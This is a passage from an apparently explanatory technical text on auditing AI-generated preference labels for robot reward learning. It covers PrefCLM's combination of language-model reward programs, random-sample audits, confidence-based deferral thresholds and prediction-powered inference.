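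In a later round, once people had more experience, evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

For robot clips, a second camera view or the frames in which the gripper touches the handle might serve as evidence. The interface can easily hide the model's choice while the reviewer picks the better clip, and a program then checks whether the two answers match. This takes no longer than a review with the model's choice shown, because the reviewer has to watch the clips either way.

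### Correcting the rule instead of the labels

*PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lets people correct many preference labels at once. Several language models write short programs that score a robot's behaviour from its recorded states and actions. A person can comment on the behaviour, for example by asking a feeding robot to bring the spoon along a more natural, curved path. The language models then revise their programs, the revised programs relabel the stored comparisons, and the reward model trains on the new labels.

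PrefCLM combines the programs' scores with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining uncertain evidence. For each program, it first scales the two clips' scores, $\hat\rho^0$ and $\hat\rho^1$, so that they add up to 1. It then assigns part of the program's belief to being undecided:

$$m(\text{undecided}) = \varphi\,\big(1 - |\hat\rho^0 - \hat\rho^1|\big)$$

Wang and colleagues set $\varphi$ to 0.3 and split the rest of the belief between the clips in proportion to their scores. Suppose one program scores the clips 0.8 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.45 and 0.55. A majority vote would be tied. PrefCLM multiplies the programs' beliefs together, removes the contradictory combinations and rescales what is left. The result is 70% for the first clip, 25% for the second and 5% undecided, because the first program's scores are much further apart.

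A person can also label 15 pairs at the start, and PrefCLM rejects programs that don't match those labels often enough. In simulation, PrefCLM performed about as well as scripted teachers on most tasks.

Ten people then tried the feeding robot and gave comments at three points during training. They rated PrefCLM higher than both the original robot and a version trained with a single language model. But both trained versions used people's comments, so the study doesn't show how much the comments helped. It also didn't measure label accuracy.

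Revising a program can remove a systematic error that a reviewer would otherwise have to correct thousands of times. It is also riskier, because a misunderstood comment can introduce thousands of new errors. A random audit after each revision would help detect them.

### How to run an audit

To check the 8,000 unflagged labels that the scheme keeps, a person judges 200 of them, drawn at random, without seeing the model's answers. If 10 of the labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.5% to 9%. The whole set would then contain about 400 wrong labels, and plausibly anywhere from 200 to 720.

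The auditor's own mistakes matter too. If the model's true error rate is $e$ and the person's is $h$, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on a share of two-way comparisons equal to

$$e(1-h) + h(1-e)$$

With $h$ at 5%, this gives 5% even if the model makes no mistakes, so all 10 apparent errors could be the auditor's. A second person should judge those 10 comparisons again, ideally with more footage, before anyone counts them as model errors.

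#### Resetting the deferral threshold

The audit is more useful if the scheme sorts the results by the model's confidence. Suppose it had kept every label with a confidence above 70%, and the confirmed errors were distributed like this:

| Model's confidence | Labels audited | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 80–90% | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| 70–80% | 40 | 6 | 15% |

If people get 5% of comparisons wrong and a wrong label is as bad as having to ask a person 20 questions, asking a person is worthwhile when the model's error rate is above 10%. The model's error rate is above 10% in the bottom group, even though it is 5% overall. The scheme should therefore raise its threshold from 70% to 80%.

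This would send about 1,600 of the 8,000 labels to people, which would take 1.8 hours. It would remove about 240 model errors and add about 80 human ones. However, the model's error rate in this group is very uncertain because it comes from 6 errors in 40 labels, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 30%. Auditing another 100 labels from the group would take about 7 minutes and could prevent many unnecessary questions.

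People have already answered the deferred comparisons, so checking the model's proposed labels against those answers can also show when to lower the threshold. If the model was right on nearly all the comparisons where its confidence was between 60% and 70%, people don't need to label comparisons in that range.

#### Repeating the audit as the robot learns

As the robot improves and its clips become harder to tell apart, the same confidence score can come with a much higher error rate, so the audit has to be repeated.

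In a scheme like ROVED, auditing 10 kept labels from each round would take 40 seconds and give a sample of 200 every 20 rounds. If the error rate rose from 5% to 15%, the expected number of errors in that sample would rise from 10 to 30, which would be hard to miss. A rise to 7% would produce only about 14 errors, which could easily look like chance. Each decision should rely on recent audits, since including older ones could obscure a recent rise in errors.

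#### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

A random audit can also correct an average that the model has estimated from a large number of comparisons. The method is called prediction-powered inference. If the model gives answers $f(X_j)$ on $N$ comparisons and people give answers $Y_i$ on a random sample of $n$, the corrected average is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

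Suppose a VLM labels a robot's new policy as better than its old one in 60% of 10,000 comparisons. People also label 200 of these, chosen at random. In that sample, the new policy is labeled better 62% of the time by the VLM and 55% of the time by people. The VLM overestimates by 7 percentage points, so the corrected figure for all 10,000 comparisons is 53%. If the VLM's labels differ from people's on 10% of comparisons, this estimate is about as precise as one based on 500 human labels alone.

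*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies the method to robot testing. It uses a simulator in place of the VLM, and real trials in randomly chosen environments in place of human labels. The same approach could show whether people think a robot is improving, without asking them to judge every comparison. But it corrects only the average, so the wrong labels would stay in the reward model's training data.
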